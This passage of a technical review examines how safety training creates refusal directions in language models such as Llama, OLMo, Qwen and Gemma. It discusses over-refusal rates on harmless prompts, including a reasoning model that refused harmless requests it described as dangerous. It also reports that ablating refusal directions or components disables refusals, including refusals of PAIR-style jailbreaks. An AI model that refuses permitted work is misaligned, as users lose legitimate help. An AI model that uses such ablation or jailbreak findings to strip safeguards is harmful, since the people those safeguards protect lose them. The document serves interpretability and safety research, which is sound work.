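The dominant component responds to the harmful subject. The second responds to hypothetical framing and makes refusal less likely, while the fifth responds to a name that often appears in role-playing jailbreaks and makes refusal slightly more likely. The sixth responds to an imagined scenario combined with an instruction to begin the reply cheerfully, a pattern typical of PAIR jailbreaks. When Pan and colleagues removed the sixth component, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other jailbreaks. This is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the model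 to use cues other than harm. Some of those cues probably reflect the jailbreaks in this training set.

Pan and colleagues also suggest that the usual refusal direction combines several of these components, but their measurements make that doubtful. The direction had a cosine near zero with every component they checked, up to 100 per layer. An equal mixture of five perpendicular components would have a cosine of 0.45 with each, and an equal mixture of 100 would have a cosine of 0.1. The refusal direction must therefore either combine many of these components, each with a very small weight, or lie mostly outside the space they span.

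### New features or stronger ones?

The safety residual space can include features the model had before safety training, because training can strengthen them. Pan and colleagues claim that the space contains only features that developed during safety training. They argue that an existing feature, such as recognising toxic content, would need no change and so would not appear. But if training makes the harm signal in the earlier example 1.5 times as strong and changes nothing else, *A* − *I* has a single piece, with both *v* and *u* along the harm axis and σ = 0.5, and the existing harm feature makes up the entire space.

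The dominant component may be an existing feature that training strengthened, since it responds to harmful subjects, which a chat model could already recognise. Because the starting model had already been through Meta's safety training, the experiment can show what extra training against jailbreaks changed, but not what the first safety training added to the base model. Pan and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that every direction in the space helps with the training objective. But a strengthened feature would also help, so the proof doesn't show that the directions are new.

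The training set is also too small to determine the map uniquely. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so each row of *A*, together with its entry in *t*, has 4,097 unknowns, but the training set has only 2,600 prompts, with one activation each. Many maps can therefore fit the data perfectly, and the components depend partly on which one the fitting procedure selects.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, applied a similar method to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The measured effective rank was 2.0 to 3.9 times lower when both models received the chat template than when the base model received plain text. Pan and colleagues avoided this formatting problem by starting from a chat model.

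Even with matching templates, the main direction of change on harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the chat model's refusal direction. Most of the change was a shift that also occurred on harmless prompts. Subtracting the average shift on harmless prompts raised the cosine to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

The corrected result still can't distinguish a new direction from a stronger one. With *c* again the chat model's refusal direction and *b* its counterpart in the base model, the average of Nakamura's corrected changes is exactly

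(chat harmful − base harmful) − (chat harmless − base harmless) = *c* − *b*

If the base model already had the chat direction at half its length, then *b* = ½*c* and *c* − *b* = ½*c*. The cosine between *c* − *b* and *c* would be 1, even though training had only doubled the length of an existing direction.

Nakamura also found that a low effective rank isn't unique to safety. Before the harmless shift was subtracted, 12 to 17 components held 95% of the change on harmful prompts. Ordinary contrasts such as English versus French had ranks only about two to three times as high. A component's size also doesn't reliably indicate its effect. In Llama, ablating the largest component lowered refusals from 97% to 84%, while the refusal rate was 99% with the second largest ablated.

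### How the first token of a refusal moves an activation

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), Labunets instead starts from the training objective and works out which way that objective pushes activations. The study uses OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, and covers only the first token of each refusal.

Let *h* be the last-layer activation just before the reply. The model gives each token *k* in its vocabulary a score

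*o*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + a constant

where *w*ₖ is the token's output vector. It converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If the refusal in the training data begins with token *r*, the loss for that token is

−log *p*ᵣ = −*o*ᵣ + log(e^*o*₁ + e^*o*₂ + …)

Raising the score of any token *k* changes this loss at a rate of *p*ₖ, minus 1 if *k* is the correct token. Each score changes with *h* in the direction of its output vector, so the change in *h* that lowers the loss fastest is

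*w*ᵣ − (*p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + *p*₃*w*₃ + …)

This pushes the activation towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently expects. Separating out token *r* gives the equivalent form

(1 − *p*ᵣ)(*w*ᵣ − *w̄*)

where *w̄* is the average output vector of all the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. When the model gives the refusal's opening a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99 times the difference between the two vectors. At 99%, it is only 0.01 times the difference, so the push fades as the model learns.

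Training changes weights rather than activations, so how the activations actually move also depends on how each one responds to each weight. Labunets measured this movement by taking one tiny training step on a single example, recording the change in activations, and restoring the original weights.

The derivation also suggests that part of refusal execution could come from pretraining. A base model already has an output vector for every token, including those that open refusals, so refusal training could begin by pushing activations along these existing vectors. This would help explain why adding a chat model's refusal direction can make a base model refuse.

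### Why repeated openings give a nearly one-dimensional change

If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", every example pushes activations towards the same output vector. The expected tokens vary between prompts, but the shared push can still dominate. Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. For a matrix *M* with one row per example and singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, it is

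sr(*M*) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The value is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and it is higher when they spread more evenly over several directions.

Take an invented set of 80 refusals. Write each refusal as a row with one column for every token in the vocabulary, and put a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. The columns are at right angles because no refusal has two first tokens. The squared singular values are then just the number of refusals that start with each token, and they add up to 80. The stable rank is therefore 80 divided by the count of the most common opening:

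| Openings in the 80 refusals | Largest count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 80 | 1 |
| 60 the same, 20 all different | 60 | 1.33 |
| Eight equal groups | 10 | 8 |

The second row has 21 different openings but a much lower stable rank than the third, which has eight. A few unusual refusals hardly affect the stable rank when one stock opening dominates.

The pushes on activations can be more concentrated than the openings because different tokens may have similar output vectors. Suppose the output vectors of the eight openings in the last row have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.8 with one another. Ignoring the tokens the model expects, the stable rank of the pushes is 8/(1 + 7 × 0.8) = 1.21 instead of 8. Varied wording therefore spreads out the pushes only if the output vectors also point in varied directions.

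Labunets tested this without training the model, by pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different first tokens. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the number of different first tokens. The rise soon levelled off at the last layer, where the stable rank was about half that at layer 7.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change predictions for the first few tokens of the reply and leave later predictions close to the base model's. This gives some support for considering only the first token, although doing so leaves out most of each refusal.

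### Comparing training steps with the refusal direction

To test whether such steps could produce the refusal direction, Labunets compared them with the direction in the finished chat model. The steps used three kinds of target for the same prompts: refusals, harmful replies obtained after ablation, and random English tokens. On average, training on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while training on either of the other targets moved them in the opposite direction. This was clearest at layer 7, one of the layers where ablating the direction has the largest effect.

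At that layer, the main axis of the activation changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction (a share of 31%). With 60 prompts per set, the stable rank of the changes was about 1 to 3. Differences between individual harmful activations and the harmless average had a similar stable rank.

The agreement is weaker beyond the average direction. Labunets removed the averages and compared the remaining directions of variation in the training steps and in the activations. At the last layer, refusals matched better than the other two targets. At layer 7, the match depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal, so the evidence at that layer mainly concerns the average direction.

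These measurements also come from a model that already refuses. Its refusal mechanism affects how a training step moves its activations, so the steps could align with the refusal direction because the direction is already there. To show that such steps created the direction, we would need to follow training from the base model onwards.

Labunets tested the effect of varied openings more directly by fine-tuning a model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it normally answers. Labunets trained separate copies of the model on refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, in nearly equal numbers, and compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings generally had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. Across all of training, ablation lowered the refusal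 rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen.

Because the questions were harmless, the shape of this refusal mechanism can't come from harm recognition. The experiment shows that the wording of refusals can affect how concentrated refusal execution is. It is weaker evidence about where refusal execution comes from, because the starting model could already refuse and may have learned only to extend refusal to chemistry questions. The experiment also tested only one small model and ablated only one direction at a time.

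### When the direction appears in OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI has released the base version of this model, snapshots taken after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the final chat model. Labunets computed a refusal direction in each one from 60 AdvBench prompts. The base model refused very little, and ablating its direction had almost no effect. All the later models refused nearly every prompt.

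The direction after supervised fine-tuning was already closely aligned with the final one, but ablating it removed far fewer refusals than ablating the directions from later stages. Ablation had a similarly weak effect in the supervised fine-tuned Llama model that Du and colleagues tested. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore establish the direction before the model fully depends on it. The stages differ in data and training objective, so this comparison can't show why ablation had a larger effect at later stages.

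It is also too early to call the direction new. Labunets acknowledges that the base model may have other refusal mechanisms, and the model's low refusal rate may partly reflect the prompt format.

### An earlier experiment with a single refusal token

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, had already studied an extreme case of repeated openings. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every input combined a task with material to apply it to. The combination determined whether an input was unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The models learned to answer every unsafe input with the same "null" token, which stood in for the stock phrases of real refusals, so the targets for unsafe inputs had a stable rank of exactly 1 in Labunets's terms.

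After safety training, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. One direction accounted for about 62% of the variance within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% within the safe one. This fits the view that uniform refusals produce a concentrated change, but the 62% describes only how unsafe inputs differ from one another and excludes the shift they all share.

Jain and colleagues also examined how safety fine-tuning changed the weights of the MLP blocks. The change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, and its outputs were nearly at right angles to those the old weights could produce. Part of that angle is expected, because the first layer of an MLP block usually maps activations into a larger space, most of which the old weights can't reach. The change from ordinary instruction training is a more useful comparison, and its outputs were much closer to those of the old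 weights. Moving the weights further in the direction of the safety change made models with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks, and they still handled safe inputs well.

These results support the view that safety training can add a fairly separate response to unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. But for those models they compared pretrained versions with chat versions, so the difference includes the effects of all post-training.

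### The objection that safety has no subspace of its own

If safety training adds a separate response, some directions in the weights might affect safety and little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and took the main directions of the difference. They then trained the chat model further, either on mathematics or on harmful replies, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions.

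The directions captured about the same share of both changes as random directions did, but what they captured had more effect on behaviour. These are the results for two of the models when half of the possible directions were kept:

| Model | Measure | Before training | Full change | Main directions only | Randomly chosen directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Mathematics accuracy | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
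| | Harmfulness, from 1 to 5 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics accuracy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| | Harmfulness, from 1 to 5 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify learning of any kind and aren't specific to safety. The directions clearly affect both tasks, but not equally. In Llama 2, the main directions preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were 60% and 50%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but given the larger gap for harmfulness, the directions could still have some connection with safety.

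The researchers also trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful replies, then removed the main directions from the resulting weight change. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together, so removing these directions couldn't filter out only the harmful part.

Finally, they compared the weight changes with one another. They expected that, if safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training would alter the same directions in opposite ways. Instead, the changes from harmful training and mathematical training overlapped most. This is strong evidence that harmful training doesn't simply reverse safety training, but it could still override a safety mechanism by changing something else.

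To separate safety from the rest of post-training, Ponkshe and colleagues trained two base models only on replies labelled safe. Of the weight changes they compared, those from safety training and mathematical training overlapped most. But the safety training made the models only slightly safer. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scores 1.74. Its weight changes may therefore be a poor example of what successful safety training does.

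### How far the objection applies to activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on math problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. For each set, they found the directions that account for most of the activations' squared length, then measured how much these directions overlapped between sets. The math and harmful sets overlapped more than chance would predict, and sometimes more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. The researchers concluded that safety isn't linearly separable in activations either.

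Two sets of activations can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmful activations are scattered closely around the point (2, 1) in a plane and harmless ones around (2, −1). Both sets spread in every direction within the plane, so their subspaces overlap completely. Yet their averages differ by (0, 2), and the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly. A refusal direction is this kind of difference between averages, so subspace overlap isn't evidence against it.

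The main test also uses activations from the last token of the generated reply, whereas studies of refusal usually use activations from before the reply begins. Ponkshe and colleagues got similar results at earlier tokens, but that doesn't affect the geometric point.

They say their claims are compatible with refusal directions and other successful ways of steering activations. They dispute a stronger assumption, that safety has its own stable subspace, which researchers can edit without affecting anything else and which survives further training. Their objection is a reason to doubt that any component of the refusal direction is purely safety-specific, but not to doubt that the direction exists or controls refusal.

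The way developers train a model may also affect how separate its safety is. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only on jailbreaks paired with safe replies:

| Training | Success of one set of jailbreaks | MMLU score |
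|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3 |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5 |

Models that Mou and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way often refused harmless requests, which may explain much of the fall in the knowledge score. The weight change from LoRA was largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights, while the change from ordinary fine-tuning overlapped with them more. Ponkshe and colleagues compared weight changes with one another instead, so the two results can both be true. Mou and colleagues' result shows that the same safety data can produce a fairly separate change or one that disrupts much of the model, depending on which weights training can change.

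## Following the refusal direction through pretraining and post-training

Most comparisons of base and chat models use one snapshot from before post-training and one from after it. A longer series of snapshots can show whether the refusal direction was already forming during pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI has released such a series for OLMo-3-7B, covering pretraining and the stages of post-training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson used it to compare how the refusal direction and the model's representation of moral content developed.

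### Moral content takes shape early

Reblitz-Richardson represented moral content by three directions, taken from stories about everyday choices, fables, and statements about conduct. Each direction is the average activation on morally loaded passages minus the average on neutral ones. For example, a driver might stop to help a fallen cyclist in one passage and merely slow down near a cyclist in its neutral counterpart. Together the three directions span the moral subspace, which Reblitz-Richardson followed through 25 snapshots:

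| Snapshot | Cosine with the subspace at the end of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Step 1,000 of pretraining | 0.869 |
| End of pretraining | 0.999 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.757 |
| During reinforcement learning | 0.757 to 0.759 |

A cosine of 0.757 is an angle of about 40 degrees, with 57% of the squared length still along the old directions. Reblitz-Richardson describes the change as a single rotation, because a simple classifier still separates moral from neutral text perfectly and the representation keeps the same number of dimensions. That description is reasonable, but these measurements don't quite establish it. The classifier scored 100% at every snapshot, so it couldn't have shown an improvement, and fine-tuning could also have produced the same cosine by adding something new alongside the old directions.

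The value at step 1,000 is surprisingly high so early in training. At that point the subspace may largely reflect the vocabulary of moral stories. An earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), found a similar pattern in a small OLMo 2 model. The angles between directions for six kinds of moral concern settled into a lasting range between steps 2,000 and 5,000, then widened slowly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and chat models from seven families and also concluded that post-training changes moral geometry without creating it. The changes differed between families, so the 40 degrees may be specific to OLMo-3.

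### A precursor with a cosine of 0.155

Reblitz-Richardson computed the refusal direction in the chat model as the usual difference in means between 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, at a template token just before the reply. The same calculation in the base model gives a possible precursor of the chat direction. The cosine between the two is 0.155, so only 2.4% of either direction's squared length lies along the other.

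The measured cosine of 0.155 is above two baselines for chance. The first is the average absolute cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions, which is about √(2/(π*d*)), or 0.012 for OLMo-3's 4,096 dimensions. This baseline is too low because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and two unrelated directions can overlap simply because both favour those high-variance directions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also drew random vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations. In this matched null, 95% of the cosines fell below 0.070, about half the measured value.

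A different matched null would make the precursor look weaker. At the template token, the chat model's activations vary mainly along a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson estimates how many with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal axis. If *k* axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is *k*. In OLMo-3 it is 14.7. Random vectors confined to so few dimensions overlap a good deal, and the study's matched null for two directions read at this token in the chat model is 0.41. A cosine of 0.155 wouldn't stand out against that.

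Noise in the estimates can't explain the low cosine, because both directions have a repeatability of 0.99. Reblitz-Richardson measured repeatability by splitting the prompts in half 200 times and comparing the directions from the two halves. If the halves have a cosine of *q*, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*q*/(1 + *q*), estimates how closely directions from two full-sized samples would agree. Correcting for the remaining noise raises the cosine between the two directions only to 0.156.

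The precursor also didn't move closer to the chat direction late in pretraining. Its cosine with the chat direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 snapshots. However, all 13 come from stage 3, which *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, describes as an extension to longer contexts after the main pretraining and a middle stage. Training on long documents is unlikely to teach refusal, so these snapshots are weak evidence about the rest of pretraining.

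Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, but the two figures cover different periods. Matching the periods gives a fairer comparison:

| Period | Moral subspace | Refusal direction or its precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining, compared with the end of pretraining | 0.999 | 0.93, rising to 1.0 |
| Base model compared with post-trained model | 0.757 | 0.155 |

The moral directions and the refusal direction were both stable by the end of pretraining, and post-training changed both. It changed the refusal direction far more, though part of that difference may come from where the activations were read. The moral directions are averaged over the tokens of ordinary text, while the refusal direction is read at a template token, whose role a model learns mainly in post-training. A useful control would be to compare a direction unrelated to refusal at that same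 token before and after post-training.

It is also unclear what the precursor represents. About 0.33 of its length lies in the moral subspace, compared with 0.14 for the chat direction, which would fit a base direction made mostly of harm and topic. But a companion paper on methods, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), gives a reason not to rely on such projections at the template token, where moral directions that should have scored high reached only 0.40 to 0.47, while random ones reached 0.557. A low score at that token therefore can't show that the refusal direction lacks moral content.

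Wang and colleagues got frequent refusals from this same base model with a dialogue format, so a new direction doesn't necessarily mean a new ability to refuse. If the prompts used to find the precursor drew few refusals, the precursor may miss whatever produces refusals, like the base direction that Du and colleagues took from Llama. Adding OLMo-3's chat direction to its base model, or ablating it there, would be a better test of whether the mechanism is new.

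### Swapping slices of the moral subspace

The same study asks what the chat model's refusal signal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching, which copies part of the model's activity on one request into its run on a matched one. The pairs resemble a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a request for help keeping honest records of them. If *x* is the activation on one request and *y* the activation on its twin, a patch restricted to a subspace gives

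*x′* = *x* + *P*(*y* − *x*)

where *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. If *P* keeps everything, *x* simply becomes *y*. Each patch changes how far the activation at the template token extends along the refusal direction. The transfer is the change from a restricted patch divided by the change from a full one.

Reblitz-Richardson began with the single direction along which moral and neutral passages differ most, then widened the subspace to 3, 8 and 16 dimensions. As a comparison, the study measured transfer to a judgment direction, which separates activations just before the model approves of something from those just before it disapproves. These are the results for 42 pairs of requests, with 95% intervals for refusal:

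| Dimensions patched | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

Beyond three dimensions, adding moral content continues to shift the judgment signal but has no further effect on refusal. Refusal transfer also levels off at a value close to the 0.33 transferred by patching a single harm direction. Random directions transfer almost nothing. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal depends on a harm signal and not on the broader moral content that the model uses to judge actions. The refusal column roughly follows a one-parameter rule, the smaller of 0.25 and the judgment transfer, but many other rules would fit because there are only four points and three of them are nearly level.

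The single direction in the first row captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral passages, and it is the closest to the harm direction of those in the subspace. Patching it still has almost no effect on either signal, so geometry can be a misleading guide to what a direction does.

"A single harm signal" also claims too much, since the harm direction by itself leaves two thirds of refusal's response unexplained. The separate patches from the first 23 pairs show where the rest might lie:

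| What was patched | Change in the refusal signal | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.0833 | 100% |
| Everything outside the three-dimensional moral subspace | −0.0636 | 76% |
| The moral subspace | −0.0282 | 34% |
| The harm direction | −0.0261 | 31% |
| The moral subspace with the harm direction removed | −0.0133 | 16% |
| Three random dimensions | −0.0005 | Under 1% |

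If the effects add up, as they roughly do for the moral subspace and its complement, the harm direction and the rest of the moral subspace together explain 47% of the response. About half then comes from something else, such as other aspects of harm, the topic or the wording. The result supports the claim that broad moral content adds little to refusal more strongly than the claim that one harm signal drives it. The 16% is also uncertain. Its interval excludes zero, but the measured effect is smaller than 0.0238, the smallest change the experiment was designed to detect.

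### How firm is the result?

The 42 pairs come from a first run of 23 and a second of 19. The second run alone showed a similar plateau, at 0.16 to 0.22, but was inconclusive by the study's rules. Both runs used the same judgment measurements, so only the refusal half of the comparison has been repeated. Reblitz-Richardson's interval for the gap between the two kinds of transfer ran from −0.07 to 0.39, and excluding zero would take about 140 pairs.

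The interpretation also changed during the work, according to the companion paper. The main conclusion from the first 11 pairs was that refusal depended on features outside the moral subspace. With 23 pairs, it was that patching the moral subspace changed refusal less than a full patch did. The harm-signal account came only with the tests of progressively wider subspaces. Reblitz-Richardson published these revisions, which makes the work easier to trust, but no other group has yet replicated it.

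The interchange test measures only an internal signal, not whether the model refuses. OLMo-3 is poorly suited to testing the effect on refusals because it refuses so few requests. Of the requests that Reblitz-Richardson graded as having the most harmful intent, it refused only about 17%.

Low baseline refusal also makes it harder to tell from ablation how thoroughly the direction controls refusal. Ablating the direction lowered refusals from 25% to zero on a mixture of borderline and harmful requests, while accuracy on moral questions went from 75% to 73%. On a more clearly harmful set, refusals fell from 57.5% to zero, which is stronger evidence.

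Ablating the direction from activations at one layer instead raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model newly refused 33 of the 38 requests it had answered and answered 17 of the 62 it had refused. Ablating five random directions changed nothing. Ablation sets every request's component along the direction to zero. If answered requests normally lie below zero and refused ones above it, ablation pushes the two groups towards each other, which may explain the errors of both kinds. The direction clearly matters to the decision, but ablating it here did not simply remove refusal.

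### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS give different answers

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the interchange test in two other chat models. The figures are transfers at the widest subspace tested:

| Model and layer | To refusal | To judgment | To refusal, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
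| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 14 | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral subspace moves refusal as much as it moves judgment, while the harm direction alone moves refusal much less. Llama's refusal therefore seems to depend on broad moral content. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson built a four-dimensional harm subspace and measured how much it captured of the moral directions that drive Llama's refusal. It captured 21%, compared with 24% for a subspace built from positive and negative sentiment, so the moral directions don't simply represent harm.

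Ablation results support this account. In Llama, ablation lowered refusals only from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on 48 moral questions fell from 75% to 60%. Ablating random directions left accuracy at about 75%. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, the same kind of ablation removed all refusals and left moral accuracy within the range seen with random directions.

Qwen falls in between. Its refusal transfer clearly exceeds that of the harm direction, but with 19 pairs the gap between refusal and judgment could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.25, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the result indeterminate. The same caution should apply to OLMo-3 at layer 12, where the gap is only 0.10. The sharp contrast between refusal and judgment in OLMo-3 appears at layer 16, so it depends partly on the choice of layer.

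Reblitz-Richardson used an earlier layer for Llama because, at layer 16, copying in harmful content raised the model's refusal signal but copying in harmless content no longer lowered it. Harmless content still lowered the signal at layers 8 to 14, so Llama's refusal seems to be largely determined by layer 16. In OLMo-3, harmless content still lowered the signal at layer 16.

GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, has no interchange result. At the end of the instruction, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.977 with the harm direction, but Reblitz-Richardson computed both from overlapping prompts there, so a close match was almost guaranteed. During the model's written reasoning, the cosine is 0.49, compared with 0.13 for moral content with harm removed, but this is only a correlation. The model's reasoning can also change its decision. It refused all seven harmless requests tested when the reasoning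 described them as dangerous, and it answered six of ten harmful requests, or five of ten on a repeat, when the reasoning excused them.

A control experiment also weakened the evidence that the harm direction changes what models say about harm. In a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task, steering along this direction had reversed 23% of Llama's replies and 33% of those from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The companion paper repeated the test on Llama and compared the harm direction with random directions of equal length. This time the harm direction reversed no replies, while random directions could reverse 61% at half strength and 83% at full strength, because the original answers were nearly tied. The Qwen result has not been checked against random directions.

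### Three ways to train a refusal

The four models differ in pretraining, size and post-training, so comparing them can't show which of these makes refusal depend on harm or on wider moral content. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) removes the first two differences by comparing two chat models built from the same Llama 3.1 base. Meta's version was more likely under pressure to choose actions that it had itself judged wrong, while Tülu 3 showed no such increase. Because the two models share a base, the difference must come from post-training.

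Nguyen and colleagues applied this kind of control to refusal by training each of three base models in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT), preceded each reply with GPT-4o's explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), trained the model to imitate a preferred reply and to favour it over a rejected one. SFT and Ra-SFT used the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so it had its own set of 11,179 prompts, built from the safety collection.

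The results below give the success rate of a set of mostly disguised harmful requests, followed by the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Ra-SFT | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
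| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Every model trained with added explanations was safer and less likely to refuse harmless prompts than when trained by plain imitation. Gemma almost stopped refusing them. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that training on the reasons for refusing causes fewer needless refusals than training on stock statements.

The three refusal directions moved away from one another as well as from the base model's. In every model, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. Nguyen and colleagues plot these cosines layer by layer and give figures for one pair, SFT and ORPO in Gemma. Their cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers, so the share (the squared cosine) falls from 64% to 52%. Gemma's three directions partly converge in layers 13 to 21. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions partly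 converge, and Llama's directions converge the least.

How the direction's length changes across layers also depends on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues divided the length by the typical size of an activation and found that under SFT and ORPO it peaks in the middle-to-late layers of Llama and Qwen. Under Ra-SFT it rises gradually, with no sharp peak. Gemma's ORPO version is an exception, with its largest values in late layers.

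Since SFT and Ra-SFT used the same prompts, and SFT and ORPO did not, differences in prompts can't explain why Ra-SFT differs. The opening of the reply is a simpler explanation than a new kind of refusal. In Gemma and Qwen, Ra-SFT models begin with a reasoning block whether the request is harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, they don't yet have to produce either "I cannot" or an answer, so a direction computed there would contain less refusal execution. Labunets derived how a refusal's first word pushes on activations, and that push would be the same for both kinds of request if both replies open alike. This can't fully explain the difference, because Llama's Ra-SFT version often refuses direct requests without a reasoning block, yet Llama's three directions converge least.

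### Do early-layer effects reveal pretrained harm concepts?

Nguyen and colleagues also make a claim about origins, based on patching. They replaced the activation on a harmful prompt at one layer with the activation on a harmless prompt and measured

Δ = (*L* after patching − *L* on the harmful prompt) / (*L* on the harmless prompt − *L* on the harmful prompt)

where *L* compares the model's scores for a refusing and a complying token. A value of 1 means that the patch made the model respond as it does to the harmless prompt. In eight of the nine trained models, the effect was already positive at the first layer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that pretraining had embedded concepts of harm there.

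The effect at the first layer only weakly supports this. Activations there are still close to the vectors for individual tokens, so replacing them is much like replacing words in the prompt. If "bomb" becomes "cake", any working chat model will become more likely to answer, whether it learned about harm in pretraining or post-training. A positive effect therefore shows only that the reply depends on the words in the prompt.

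The experiment also patched the trained models and not their base models, so it can't show when they learned whatever it found. The exception, Gemma's Ra-SFT version, showed no positive effect at the first layer, although it started from the same weights as the two Gemma versions that did. If the measure detected concepts inherited from pretraining, fine-tuning shouldn't remove them so easily. Harm recognition may well be inherited, but the experiment would have to distinguish harm from vocabulary in the base model to show this.

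Their results for individual model parts are more informative. In Llama, one attention head near the output worked against refusal after all three kinds of training, with effects of −0.33 under SFT, −0.20 under Ra-SFT and −0.15 under ORPO. Three separate training runs are unlikely to have created the same head from scratch, so the base model probably already had one suited to this role, though it may not have affected refusal before training.

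### Inherited, rotated or new

Nguyen and colleagues describe changes of direction without using these verdicts, except for the harm concepts, which they regard as inherited. Reblitz-Richardson calls OLMo-3's moral content inherited but rotated and its refusal direction new. In the terms used here, the evidence supports the following:

| Component | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
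| OLMo-3's moral subspace | Stable by the end of pretraining, cosine of 0.757 after fine-tuning | Rotated |
| OLMo-3's refusal direction | Cosine of 0.155 with its precursor | Mostly new as a direction, but the base model's own refusals are untested |
| The harm direction behind part of OLMo-3's refusal | Interchange in the chat model only | Undetermined |
| Refusal directions in the models Nguyen and colleagues trained | Shift away from the base direction, different for each method | Rotated or new |
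| Harm concepts in early layers | Patching in trained models only | Inheritance plausible, not shown |

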